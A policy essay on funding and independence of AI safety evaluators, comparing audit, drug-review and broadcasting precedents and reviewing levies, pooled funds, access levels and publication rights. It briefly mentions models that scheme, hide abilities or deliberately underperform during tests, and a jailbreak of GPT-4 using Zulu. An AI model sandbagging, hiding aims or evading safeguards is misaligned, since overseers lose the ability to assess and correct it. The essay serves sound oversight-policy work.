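An evaluator can still have a conflict of interest when someone other than the company under review pays it. Investors who own a bond benefit from a high rating, while those who hope to buy it cheaply benefit from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings tended to favour their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. The lower ratings S&P gave when it charged investors may therefore also have been biased.

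Public and charitable funders also have agendas. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning medical trials, warns that trials without industry money can be biased too. An academic may want a striking result regardless of who makes the drug. In Gujarat, the court had turned to private auditors because state inspections had failed. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might not want to hear that their models are dangerous. A donor who has spent years warning about AI might be too quick to believe that the models are dangerous.

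Evaluators can also gain from developers in ways other than fees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may own shares in a developer they once worked for, or may later take a job at a company they have assessed. An evaluator that refuses all payment from developers would still have to deal with both conflicts of interest.

These conflicts of interest are less dangerous when they bias evaluators in different directions, though they do not cancel out. If a developer, a government institute and a charity each pay for a test of the same model and all three find the same danger, bias is an unlikely explanation. This holds only if the evaluators have no funders in common.

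### What research on AI can add

A limited search for research from 2025 and 2026 found no study comparing safety evaluations of the same AI model under different payers. The existing work is mostly argument. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company selling a developer both training data and evaluations has a reason to design tests that suit its client's models. It recommends that evaluators publish their financial ties, but does not measure whether these ties have changed results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language software, takes its evidence of bias from medicine and nutrition.

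*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* instead simulates a market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, several kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do. Its main experiment is about whether evaluators should keep their test questions secret.

The closest real data come from studies of software that detects fractures in medical images. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* combined four industry-funded studies and 11 others. The software caught 94 percent of fractures in the industry-funded studies and 89 percent in the rest, but it correctly cleared 86 percent of images without a fracture in the industry-funded studies and 90 percent in the rest. Both differences are within the margin of error. Software that flags more images will usually catch more fractures and raise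 more false alarms, so these figures do not show that industry funding made the products look better overall.

Of the fields discussed here, financial auditing is probably the most like AI safety evaluation. An auditor depends on records the client controls, judges the client's claims about itself, and hopes to return the following year. METR's unpaid reviews of Anthropic's risk reports share these features. AI evaluators also have fewer potential clients than auditors do, so a dispute with one developer does them more harm. They also have no settled standard for what counts as safe to match the agreed rules for what accounts should contain.

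The closest match is, awkwardly, also the field where the evidence on fees is so mixed. Pollution audits are a better comparison for simple capability tests, because a second team with the same access can repeat the measurement. A regulator could have outsiders rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. A judgement about whether a model has hidden aims would be much harder to check, because a second team might disagree and neither team could show that the other was wrong.

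## How could evaluation be paid for without the developer choosing the evaluator?

Anthropic has said that it is paying Accenture directly because there is no pooled or government source of money. Taxes, a levy on developers, a voluntary pooled fund or a charitable endowment could each provide money that no single developer controls. Legally requiring each developer to buy evaluations would be the closest match to the Blue Book, which expected every station to bear the cost of its own sustaining time.

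| Design | Who pays | Who sets the sum | Who picks the evaluator and the subject | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Ministers or Congress | A government institute | Ministers or Congress, often every year |
| Levy | Developers, by law | A public board, with a regulator's approval | The public board | The regulator or the legislature |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers that join | The members | The fund's managers | Any member, by leaving |
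| Endowment | Donors, once | The donors, and then the investment returns | Trustees | Nobody quickly, though markets can fall |
| Duty to buy | Each developer | The developer and the evaluator it hires | The developer, unless a regulator takes over the choice | The developer, by buying less, or the legislature, by repeal |

### Taxes and the two government institutes

A tax-funded government institute can run an evaluation that a developer would rather not see, because the developer neither pays for it nor chooses it. But politicians set the institute's budget and choose its leaders, and since 2023 they have changed much at both the British and American institutes.

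The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its mandate, but the institute still studies whether models might escape human control. Its funding, about £66 million a year by 2025, continued after the change of governing party and the new name.

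The American institute has had a harder time. The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute in late 2023. Its first director left in February 2025, and Fortune reported fears of layoffs there (Meyer, 2025). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tech Policy Press, CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, focuses mostly on national security, and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

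CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration replaced its original choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In June, the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop publishing the results of its model evaluations. If those reports are right, the government can stop its own evaluator from publishing results as effectively as any developer could.

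FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The administration has since asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to budget slides from its parent agency, NIST (2026), but the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress published in June, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Congress would still have to appropriate that money each year before CAISI could spend it.

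A small budget matters more when the law gives the evaluator a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed framework in which developers must submit models to CAISI before release, but may release them anyway if CAISI does not finish in time. Congress could weaken such a law just by underfunding CAISI. The FCC of the 1940s renewed licences automatically partly because it lacked staff, and an understaffed CAISI would similarly let models be released without a completed evaluation.

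The Institute for Security and Technology also makes a good case that, with only about five developers at the frontier, a government evaluator could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. CAISI's recent history supports the worry about White House control, but the British institute's example suggests that a government evaluator can do serious work when ministers fund it and mostly leave it alone.

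### The fee that pays for audit inspections

After Enron, Congress wanted a regulator for auditors that did not depend on the accounting firms it inspected, so it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board gets most of its income from a levy called the accounting support fee.

Each year the board sets a budget and then works out how much of it the levy must cover. In November 2026 it approved $350 million for 2027, which still needed the consent of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American financial regulator (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). For 2026 the levy had to cover $306 million of the $362.1 million budget, and reserves and smaller charges presumably covered the rest.

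The board then divides the bill between companies that issue shares, which owed $280.3 million in 2026, and brokers and dealers, which owed $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters. Issuing companies pay roughly in proportion to their market value, except the smallest, which pay nothing. Companies cannot easily refuse, because an auditor is not allowed to give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that has not paid.

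The board's staff decide which audits to inspect, and the companies that fund the board have no say. The board also cannot raise its income by fining more firms, because the fines go by law to scholarships for accounting students.

Under this arrangement, companies still choose their own auditors, but a second body is paid to check some of the audits afterwards. An exact copy for AI would inspect evaluators such as METR and Accenture. That might improve poor evaluations but would do little about missing ones. To get those done, a board with this kind of income would have to commission evaluations itself.

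The PCAOB also has thousands of payers, so none has much influence over it. A levy on AI developers might fall on five or ten companies, each with a large bill and a strong reason to lobby over the budget.

The levy protects the PCAOB from yearly votes in Congress, but not from the SEC, which appoints its board. The SEC forced out the board's chair in 2021 and again in 2025, both times after a new president took office. For 2026 it approved a budget 9.4 percent smaller than 2025's and cut the chair's pay by 52 percent, to about $323,000, Thomson Reuters reports. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The 2027 budget would be another 3 percent lower.

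These cuts may not be an attack on the PCAOB. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who argued that the fee "functions as a tax" and that control of the budget is a check on a powerful body. Somebody has to be able to stop a regulator with a guaranteed income from overspending. The greater threat came from Congress, where the House passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate.

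### The Food and Drug Administration's fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges the companies whose products it judges. Before 1992, the FDA often took about two years to decide whether to approve a new drug, and the company could not sell it in the meantime. That year Congress let the FDA charge fees and hire more reviewers, and the drug industry supported the change.

A drug company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee was about $4.7 million for an application that needed clinical data, plus about $440,000 a year for each approved product on the market, up to a limit. The company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot choose the reviewers. In return, the FDA commits to a goal of deciding on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. For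 entirely new drugs, these periods start when the FDA accepts the application.

To keep the fees from replacing tax funding, Congress barred the FDA from collecting them if its appropriation from Congress falls below a set floor. Congress must also renew the scheme every five years. The current authority runs until 30 September 2027.

Fees now cover well over half of the cost of the FDA's work on prescription drugs, and critics say that this makes the agency serve the companies that pay. Before each renewal of the fees, FDA officials negotiate deadlines and other commitments with the industry. The best evidence for the critics' charge is that, for the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs, the work the companies most wanted done faster, but not on watching for harm after approval. Congress loosened that restriction in 2002 and removed most of it in 2007, after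 the painkiller Vioxx was found to raise the risk of heart attacks.

Research is mixed on whether the scheme made drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as those approved at other times. The estimate was imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn at all, and the FDA disputed the data. In the same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

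Neither study separates the effect of the fees from that of the deadlines, because both were introduced together. An agency with the same deadlines but only tax money might also have rushed, and with fewer staff. An AI levy designed the same way could still easily fund quick tests before release but too little monitoring of models afterwards, and developers racing to release would accept that.

### What a levy on developers would raise

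A search for 2026 proposals found none for a levy on developers reserved for safety evaluation. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* describes the closest one, a plan from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, for a charge on the revenue of every company that sells AI models in Europe. The money would support new creative work, and the companies would get protection from legal claims over training on material they found online. Developers may well volunteer for a levy that protects them from a larger risk. Safety evaluation offers no comparable bargain unless the law first imposes a burden that developers would rather replace with a fee.

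OpenAI's revenue, about $50 billion a year, gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that all the other covered developers together had the same revenue as OpenAI, which is probably an underestimate. The levy would then have a base of $100 billion. The table sets what it would raise beside the earlier rough total of $198 million from public and charitable sources:

| Rate | OpenAI's bill | Total raised | Compared with $198 million |
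|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $25 million | $50 million | A quarter |
| 0.2% | $100 million | $200 million | About the same |
| 0.5% | $250 million | $500 million | Two and a half times |

At 0.2 percent, OpenAI would pay about 18 hours' revenue, and the money available for evaluation would roughly double. If staffing costs matched the PCAOB's, $200 million would employ about 450 people. The PCAOB spends about three-quarters of its budget on staff, or roughly $334,000 for each of the 817 people it expected to employ at the end of 2026. AI specialists cost more than accountants, and testing needs expensive computing, so half that number may be more realistic. Even 225 people would be a large organisation in a field where METR sent two employees and a contractor to investigate OpenAI's agents.

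The first-year figure would be lower, because a tax office would charge last year's actual sales, not the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. The law would also have to define revenue. Google earns money from AI inside products that it sold long before, and a developer that sells through a cloud company can count either the full price or only its own share. A developer that gives its models away would pay almost nothing, though its models may be just as dangerous. Anthropic's June proposal for federal rules would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A levy could charge developers that give models away by using the larger of two such measures.

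A levy could also fix either its rate or the budget it funds. A fixed rate of 0.2 percent would raise twice as much whenever developers' revenue doubled, whether or not evaluators had useful work for the money. Treasury officials objected to the Carnegie tax on television sets partly for this reason. The PCAOB avoids the problem by setting a budget first and then dividing the bill, but whoever approves the budget can cut it every year.

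A levy could pay for both shared methods and evaluations that developers do not want. No developer could save money by declining to take part, and the board could order a test even if every payer disliked it. Of the five designs, only a levy makes developers pay for such tests without requiring either their consent or a contract between them and the evaluator.

### Pools that a company can leave

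In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that developers voluntarily give 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund, which charities could also support. The leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million a year, and five such companies would provide between $50 million and $250 million. Koivula and Tlaie note that each contribution would be similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

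Capital spending is an awkward base for the charge because some developers rent most of their computing from companies that build data centres, so the investment appears in those companies' accounts. On the other hand, the charge would raise more as developers raced to build larger models, even if the models made no money.

The fund, rather than the companies, would select and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and would replace any evaluator that had worked with one company for a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. These are sensible precautions, and central payment resembles the pool in Gujarat. But a court order required the Gujarat factories to have an audit, whereas a developer that disliked a sanction could leave a voluntary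 fund.

Koivula and Tlaie were inspired by German boiler inspections. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery and killed someone, and more than 20 businesspeople then formed an association to inspect and insure their own boilers. The association was the forerunner of TÜV, the inspection organisations that now test cars and medical devices. Boiler owners had good reason to want faults found, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. A developer whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital bears much less of the damage, so the precedent supports a pool that pays for shared methods better than one that pays for evaluations with unwelcome findings.

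The AI Safety Fund's record fits this. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that together received just over $5 million. They include a study of how much models help people attack industrial control systems, methods for spotting AI agents that scheme, and tests of tasks that could cause large-scale harm. These are useful to every developer, and none of the titles singles out a particular company's model. The fund has also not become a regular source of income. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, its "remaining funds" will go to narrow research projects, which suggests it does not expect yearly contributions.

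A larger pool of money may follow. In his July proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for the most advanced models. It would have "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to pay for expert staff and computing. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The companies' contributions would then presumably become compulsory too, making the pool something like a levy.

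Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the SEC supervises. The White House considered a similar plan, but Claims Journal (2026) reported that its funding and the SEC's exact role remained unclear. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to proceed without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors.

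According to 李's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing that new models need. The group was considering Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, among others for scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the role and METR later sought certification, METR would be applying to a body set up by developers and advised by its own founder.

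FINRA's record gives the idea mixed support. Jeremy Kahn cites a former head of enforcement there who thinks its fines are too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. FINRA is at least overseen by the SEC, and most brokers are legally required to join it. Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

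Industry funding may still be worthwhile in a narrow role. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest dividing the work by who pays for it. Industry would pay for shared testing tools. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. This split matches the difference between the two gaps quite closely, since all developers gain from better tools but may lose from a stricter definition of safety.

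Accounting standard-setters have learned this from experience. Before 2002, the American board that writes accounting rules relied partly on contributions from the companies and accounting firms that had to follow them. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced these contributions with a compulsory fee. In 2001, fundraisers for an international accounting board asked Enron for a donation. According to an internal Andersen email that the Senate later released, Enron's chief accountant wanted to know whether a donation would give the company more access to the rule-making.

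### An endowment

A donor could give an evaluator a large sum to invest, so that it could fund its work from the returns instead of yearly grants. An endowed evaluator could publish a harsh report without worrying about the next grant, and no legislature could take the money back in a routine budget vote.

An endowment whose trustees spent 4 percent a year would need $25 for every dollar of annual income. Funding an institute the size of Britain's, at about $88 million a year, would take $2.2 billion, and replacing all the sources in the earlier total would take about $5 billion. A $5 billion gift would be huge by the standards of AI safety, but it is an eighth of the $40 billion a year that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add to American philanthropy.

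If Anthropic's founders gave an evaluator Anthropic shares, a bad report on Claude could shrink the endowment. To avoid this, the trustees would have to sell the shares soon after receiving them, even if their advisers expected the price to rise. The Ford Foundation, by comparison, took 18 years, from 1956 to 1974, to sell all its shares in the Ford Motor Company.

An endowment can pay for shared methods and for unwelcome evaluations, as long as developers cooperate, but almost nobody can correct it. The donors pick the first trustees, who usually pick their successors, and an evaluator can keep its funding even if its tests are out of date. A yearly grant at least gives the funder a regular chance to judge whether the work is good.

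### A duty to buy

Most of the American proposals of 2026 leave the developer to pay for evaluation directly. Anthropic's June plan would require each large developer to test its models and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review the findings. The blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) calls for federal minimum standards and "independent assurance" that developers meet them. The Great American AI Act would build on private verification organisations. A supporter of the act who helped develop the idea of these organisations argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

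The great advantage of a duty is that it needs no public budget for the evaluations themselves. It could also help with shared methods, though less directly than a pool. If the law required all five developers in the earlier example to buy the shared test, an evaluator could develop it once and charge each a little over 6.

A legal duty on developers to hire an evaluator is much weaker at producing unwelcome findings, for the reasons that made the Blue Book weak. A developer could satisfy the law by choosing a lenient evaluator and an easy question, much as a station could satisfy the FCC by playing cheap records in its unsold hours. The regulator would have to judge afterwards whether the evaluation had been good enough. A duty to have someone "review those findings" is also narrower than a duty to let someone look for what the developer's tests missed.

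A regulator could choose the evaluator and require the developer to pay. Britain's financial regulators already have this power. When they suspect a problem at a bank, they can order a report from an outside expert, define the questions, appoint the expert and send the bank the bill. In many cases they let the bank propose the expert and only approve the choice, which is quicker but gives the bank more influence. An AI regulator with the same power could commission an evaluation the developer didn't want without asking a legislature for the fee. It would still depend on an appropriation or a levy to pay for enough staff to know which questions to ask.

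### Which protections have worked

Long funding periods have a mixed record. Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, but still took all of that money back in one vote. The FDA's drug review fees, which Congress authorizes for five years at a time, have been much more reliable. Congress has renewed them every time since 1992, and during the 2018–19 government shutdown the FDA could keep reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, though it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

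The FDA's success probably owes less to five-year funding than to the harm a lapse would do to drug companies. They cannot sell a new drug until the FDA has finished reviewing it, so they lobby for a well-staffed FDA. If AI developers had to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, they would have a similar reason to want the evaluator well funded. A rule that lets them release the model once a deadline passes gives them the opposite incentive. The choice between these rules may affect an evaluator's budget more than any promise of multi-year money. The drawback of making developers wait is that a slow or timid evaluator could hold up useful models, and developers would press it for speed as drug companies press the FDA.

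A separate board offers less protection than its legal form suggests. The PCAOB and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting were both legally private non-profits, but politicians or their appointees changed each organisation's direction by changing who ran it. Staggered terms would slow this down but not prevent it.

The evidence for mixed funding is stronger. Most local public stations survived the loss of federal money because they had other income, while the corporation that depended on Congress closed. The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a closer precedent for evaluation. The Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 to study the harm from exhaust fumes, and agreed to pay about half each. Its board was independent of both. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, and the institute arranged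 for outside scientists to reanalyse the data. In 2000 they confirmed the main findings, a result that was surely unwelcome to many of the companies that paid for the work. This is only one case, and the institute's scientists could get the disputed data from universities, whereas evaluators of AI models have to get theirs from the developer.

Nguyen and colleagues want developers to promise money and model access in a single multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Nobody seems to have tested such an agreement yet. Anthropic's October terms with METR come closest on access, but they involve no payment and give METR no right to keep that access.

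## What would evaluators need besides money?

Besides money, evaluators would need access to models and the freedom to publish without the developer's approval. A funded evaluator that lacked either would be in much the same position as the radio networks, which made sustaining programmes that many of their affiliates refused to carry.

### What each level of access reveals

Developers and evaluators have no agreed way to describe how much access an evaluator received. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each adding to the one before.

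| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and the model's written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | The standing instructions the model works under, its safeguards, and which risky subjects its training covered | Finding obvious dangers and weaknesses |
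| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own examples and see how likely it is to produce each possible next word | How the developer ran its own tests, and the settings it uses | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Looking for hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance |

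The main weakness of AL1 is that an evaluator can ask only a limited number of questions. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 times it is asked a question. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95 percent chance. If the public asked the same question a million times, the model would give the dangerous answer about 100 times. With AL2 access, the evaluator can calculate the probability of the answer from the model's word probabilities. But this works only for answers whose wording the evaluator has thought of in advance, so it can't replace asking questions.

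Retraining also helps evaluators tell whether a model won't answer because its developer trained it to refuse or because it doesn't know. If it answers well after the evaluator has retrained it, it already had the knowledge. This matters most for models that customers can retrain too.

The case for AL3 rests partly on extrapolation from openly available models, in which researchers have used white-box methods to find harmful behaviour that questioning had missed. Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model by January 2026. They think leading developers could already offer AL2 without much added risk.

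Evaluators need both access to the model and information about it, because neither can replace the other. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. That was useful, but METR could not have checked it without seeing the results. Even a complete description of the training data would not help an evaluator much in finding a deliberately planted flaw if the evaluator could only ask the model questions. The employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR in October doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an embedded evaluator can also ask staff about things that nobody wrote down.

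### One week or four

Evaluators have often had little time before a model's release. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less mostly have to use existing tests, and usually can't design new ones or rerun those that failed. One week would also be too short for the AI Security Institute's most thorough work with human experts, which takes several weeks. Both Claude examples date from 2025, so developers may allow more time now.

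A longer evaluation period has drawbacks for both sides. The developer has to assign staff to help the evaluators and may have to delay the release. It may also keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators end up testing a version that nobody will use.

Developers also use new models internally before they release them. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. Outside evaluators could use that time, but it includes only ten business days, half of what the Code considers appropriate.

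### The security risks of letting people in

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. It lists seven risks. Someone might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, or get past its safeguards. Sensitive material might leak by accident, someone might steal an evaluator's passwords, or an evaluator's access might continue after the work ends.

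In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who works on the developer's own servers never receives a copy to leak.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of seven types of access to a model. They rate the ability to change its internal workings as the most dangerous and the ability to ask it questions as among the least dangerous, though a rival could still train an imitation on the answers. That risk is a weak reason to refuse an evaluator this access, because any paying customer can ask questions too.

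Their remedies fall into three groups:

- **Technical:** the developer keeps the model on secure hardware that lets nobody copy it out, and gives evaluators passwords that expire automatically.
- **Procedural:** the two sides vet the evaluator's staff, keep a log of each session, and close every account at the end.
- **Contractual:** the evaluator agrees to destroy data and report breaches, and to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. The developer promises legal protection for good-faith research.

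Most of these precautions are ordinary in other industries, and they make a blanket refusal hard to defend. But the ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project.

Some of the remedies could also make evaluators less independent. A developer that reads the session logs can see what an evaluator is looking for, and one that vets staff can turn away its critics. A regulator or another neutral body could do the vetting and hold the logs, opening them only after a suspected breach.

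### The right to publish

If the developer controls the report, the public can remain uninformed even when the evaluator has excellent access. In Oostrom's comparison of drug trials, selective publication accounted for most of the advantage that sponsors' drugs showed.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A report should not reveal what customers told a chatbot or help readers make a weapon. Trade secrets are a harder case. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence in November to protect trade secrets, readers could not tell whether it had removed too much.

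The EU Code of Practice has some of the clearest terms on publication. Developers that sign it agree that, after releasing their most capable models, they will give independent evaluators free access to them, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the findings. Evaluators must follow the developer's policy on reporting weaknesses, but that policy cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the danger. Developers would have to be honest about when that exception applied.

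California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. The rule covers the developer's own documents, but a legislature could extend it to evaluators' reports and let a regulator read the full text when the developer and the evaluator disagree. Readers would still not see the redacted evidence, but someone other than the developer would have made the decision to withhold it.

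### Researchers nobody invited

Some evaluators have no agreement with the developer. The researchers who got past GPT-4's safeguards with Zulu, for example, used methods open to any customer. Developers' terms of service often forbid such attempts, so a researcher can lose an account or, in theory, be sued under anti-hacking laws. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

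In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the governor's request, also supported legal protection for outside researchers. SB 53, which followed a few months later, protects certain employees who report dangers but gives outside researchers no safe harbour.

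A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but a safe harbour can deal with this by setting conditions, such as leaving other users' data alone and reporting a weakness before publishing it. A university could also vet applicants. A safe harbour can't give researchers more access than customers have, so they would be testing the finished product, with its safeguards on and after its release.

### Duties without a broadcasting licence

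The FCC could make demands of stations because they held scarce public licences, and AI developers hold nothing similar. But legislatures regularly regulate companies that have received no such favour. Drug makers and airlines must accept inspections because their products can hurt people. Harm to others is also a good reason to require AI safety evaluation, if the harm is serious enough and the evaluation is likely to reduce it.

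The scarcity of broadcast frequencies did more to justify rules about speech. In 1969 the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to air replies to personal attacks. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Courts would probably treat AI developers more like newspapers in this respect, because developers don't hold public frequencies.

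Existing law asks for less outside evaluation than one might expect:

| Source of the duty | What it requires of outside evaluation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must evaluate their most powerful models, and the EU's AI Office can evaluate them too | No general duty to use outside evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories use outside evaluators for serious risks, with exceptions | Signing is voluntary |
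| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose how far they used outsiders | They may disclose that they used none |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosure, from January 2027 | Same as California |
| US government purchasing | There appears to be no general requirement | Agencies can buy models without it |
| Liability for harm | Nothing in advance | Courts act after somebody is hurt |

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate such a model and demand access to it. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American law gives evaluators comparable backing. The effect of the EU's evaluation power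 will depend on how often the office uses it and whether it can find enough experts.

The Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already known to be safe, or unless they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception may matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. Meta declined to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act.

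The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean at least AL1, but acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently.

SB 53 covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework that describes their use of outside assessors and, before releasing a new model, report how much outsiders were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so a developer can comply without giving an outside evaluator access. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028.

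### Purchasing and lawsuits

A government that buys AI could require independent evaluation as a condition of sale. This would need no new theory of regulation, because any buyer can set conditions. The US government already does something similar for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP, under which companies that want federal customers have traditionally hired an accredited outside assessor to check their security.

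Requiring evaluations for government contracts would work only on developers that want government customers, and officials could use the same power for other purposes. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. A developer might reasonably worry that a government buyer would use an evaluation to settle an unrelated dispute.

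Lawsuits could push developers to invite evaluators even if no rule requires it. A company that carelessly injures people may have to compensate them, and a court can find a company careless even if it followed common industry practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios. A court could similarly decide that a reasonable developer would have had its model independently tested.

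The EU has also updated its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, a court can presume that its product was defective.

But liability can discourage testing, since a bad result may help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew of the danger. It also works poorly for the largest risks. Victims of a biological attack might never learn which model the attacker used, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

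### The FRONTIER Act

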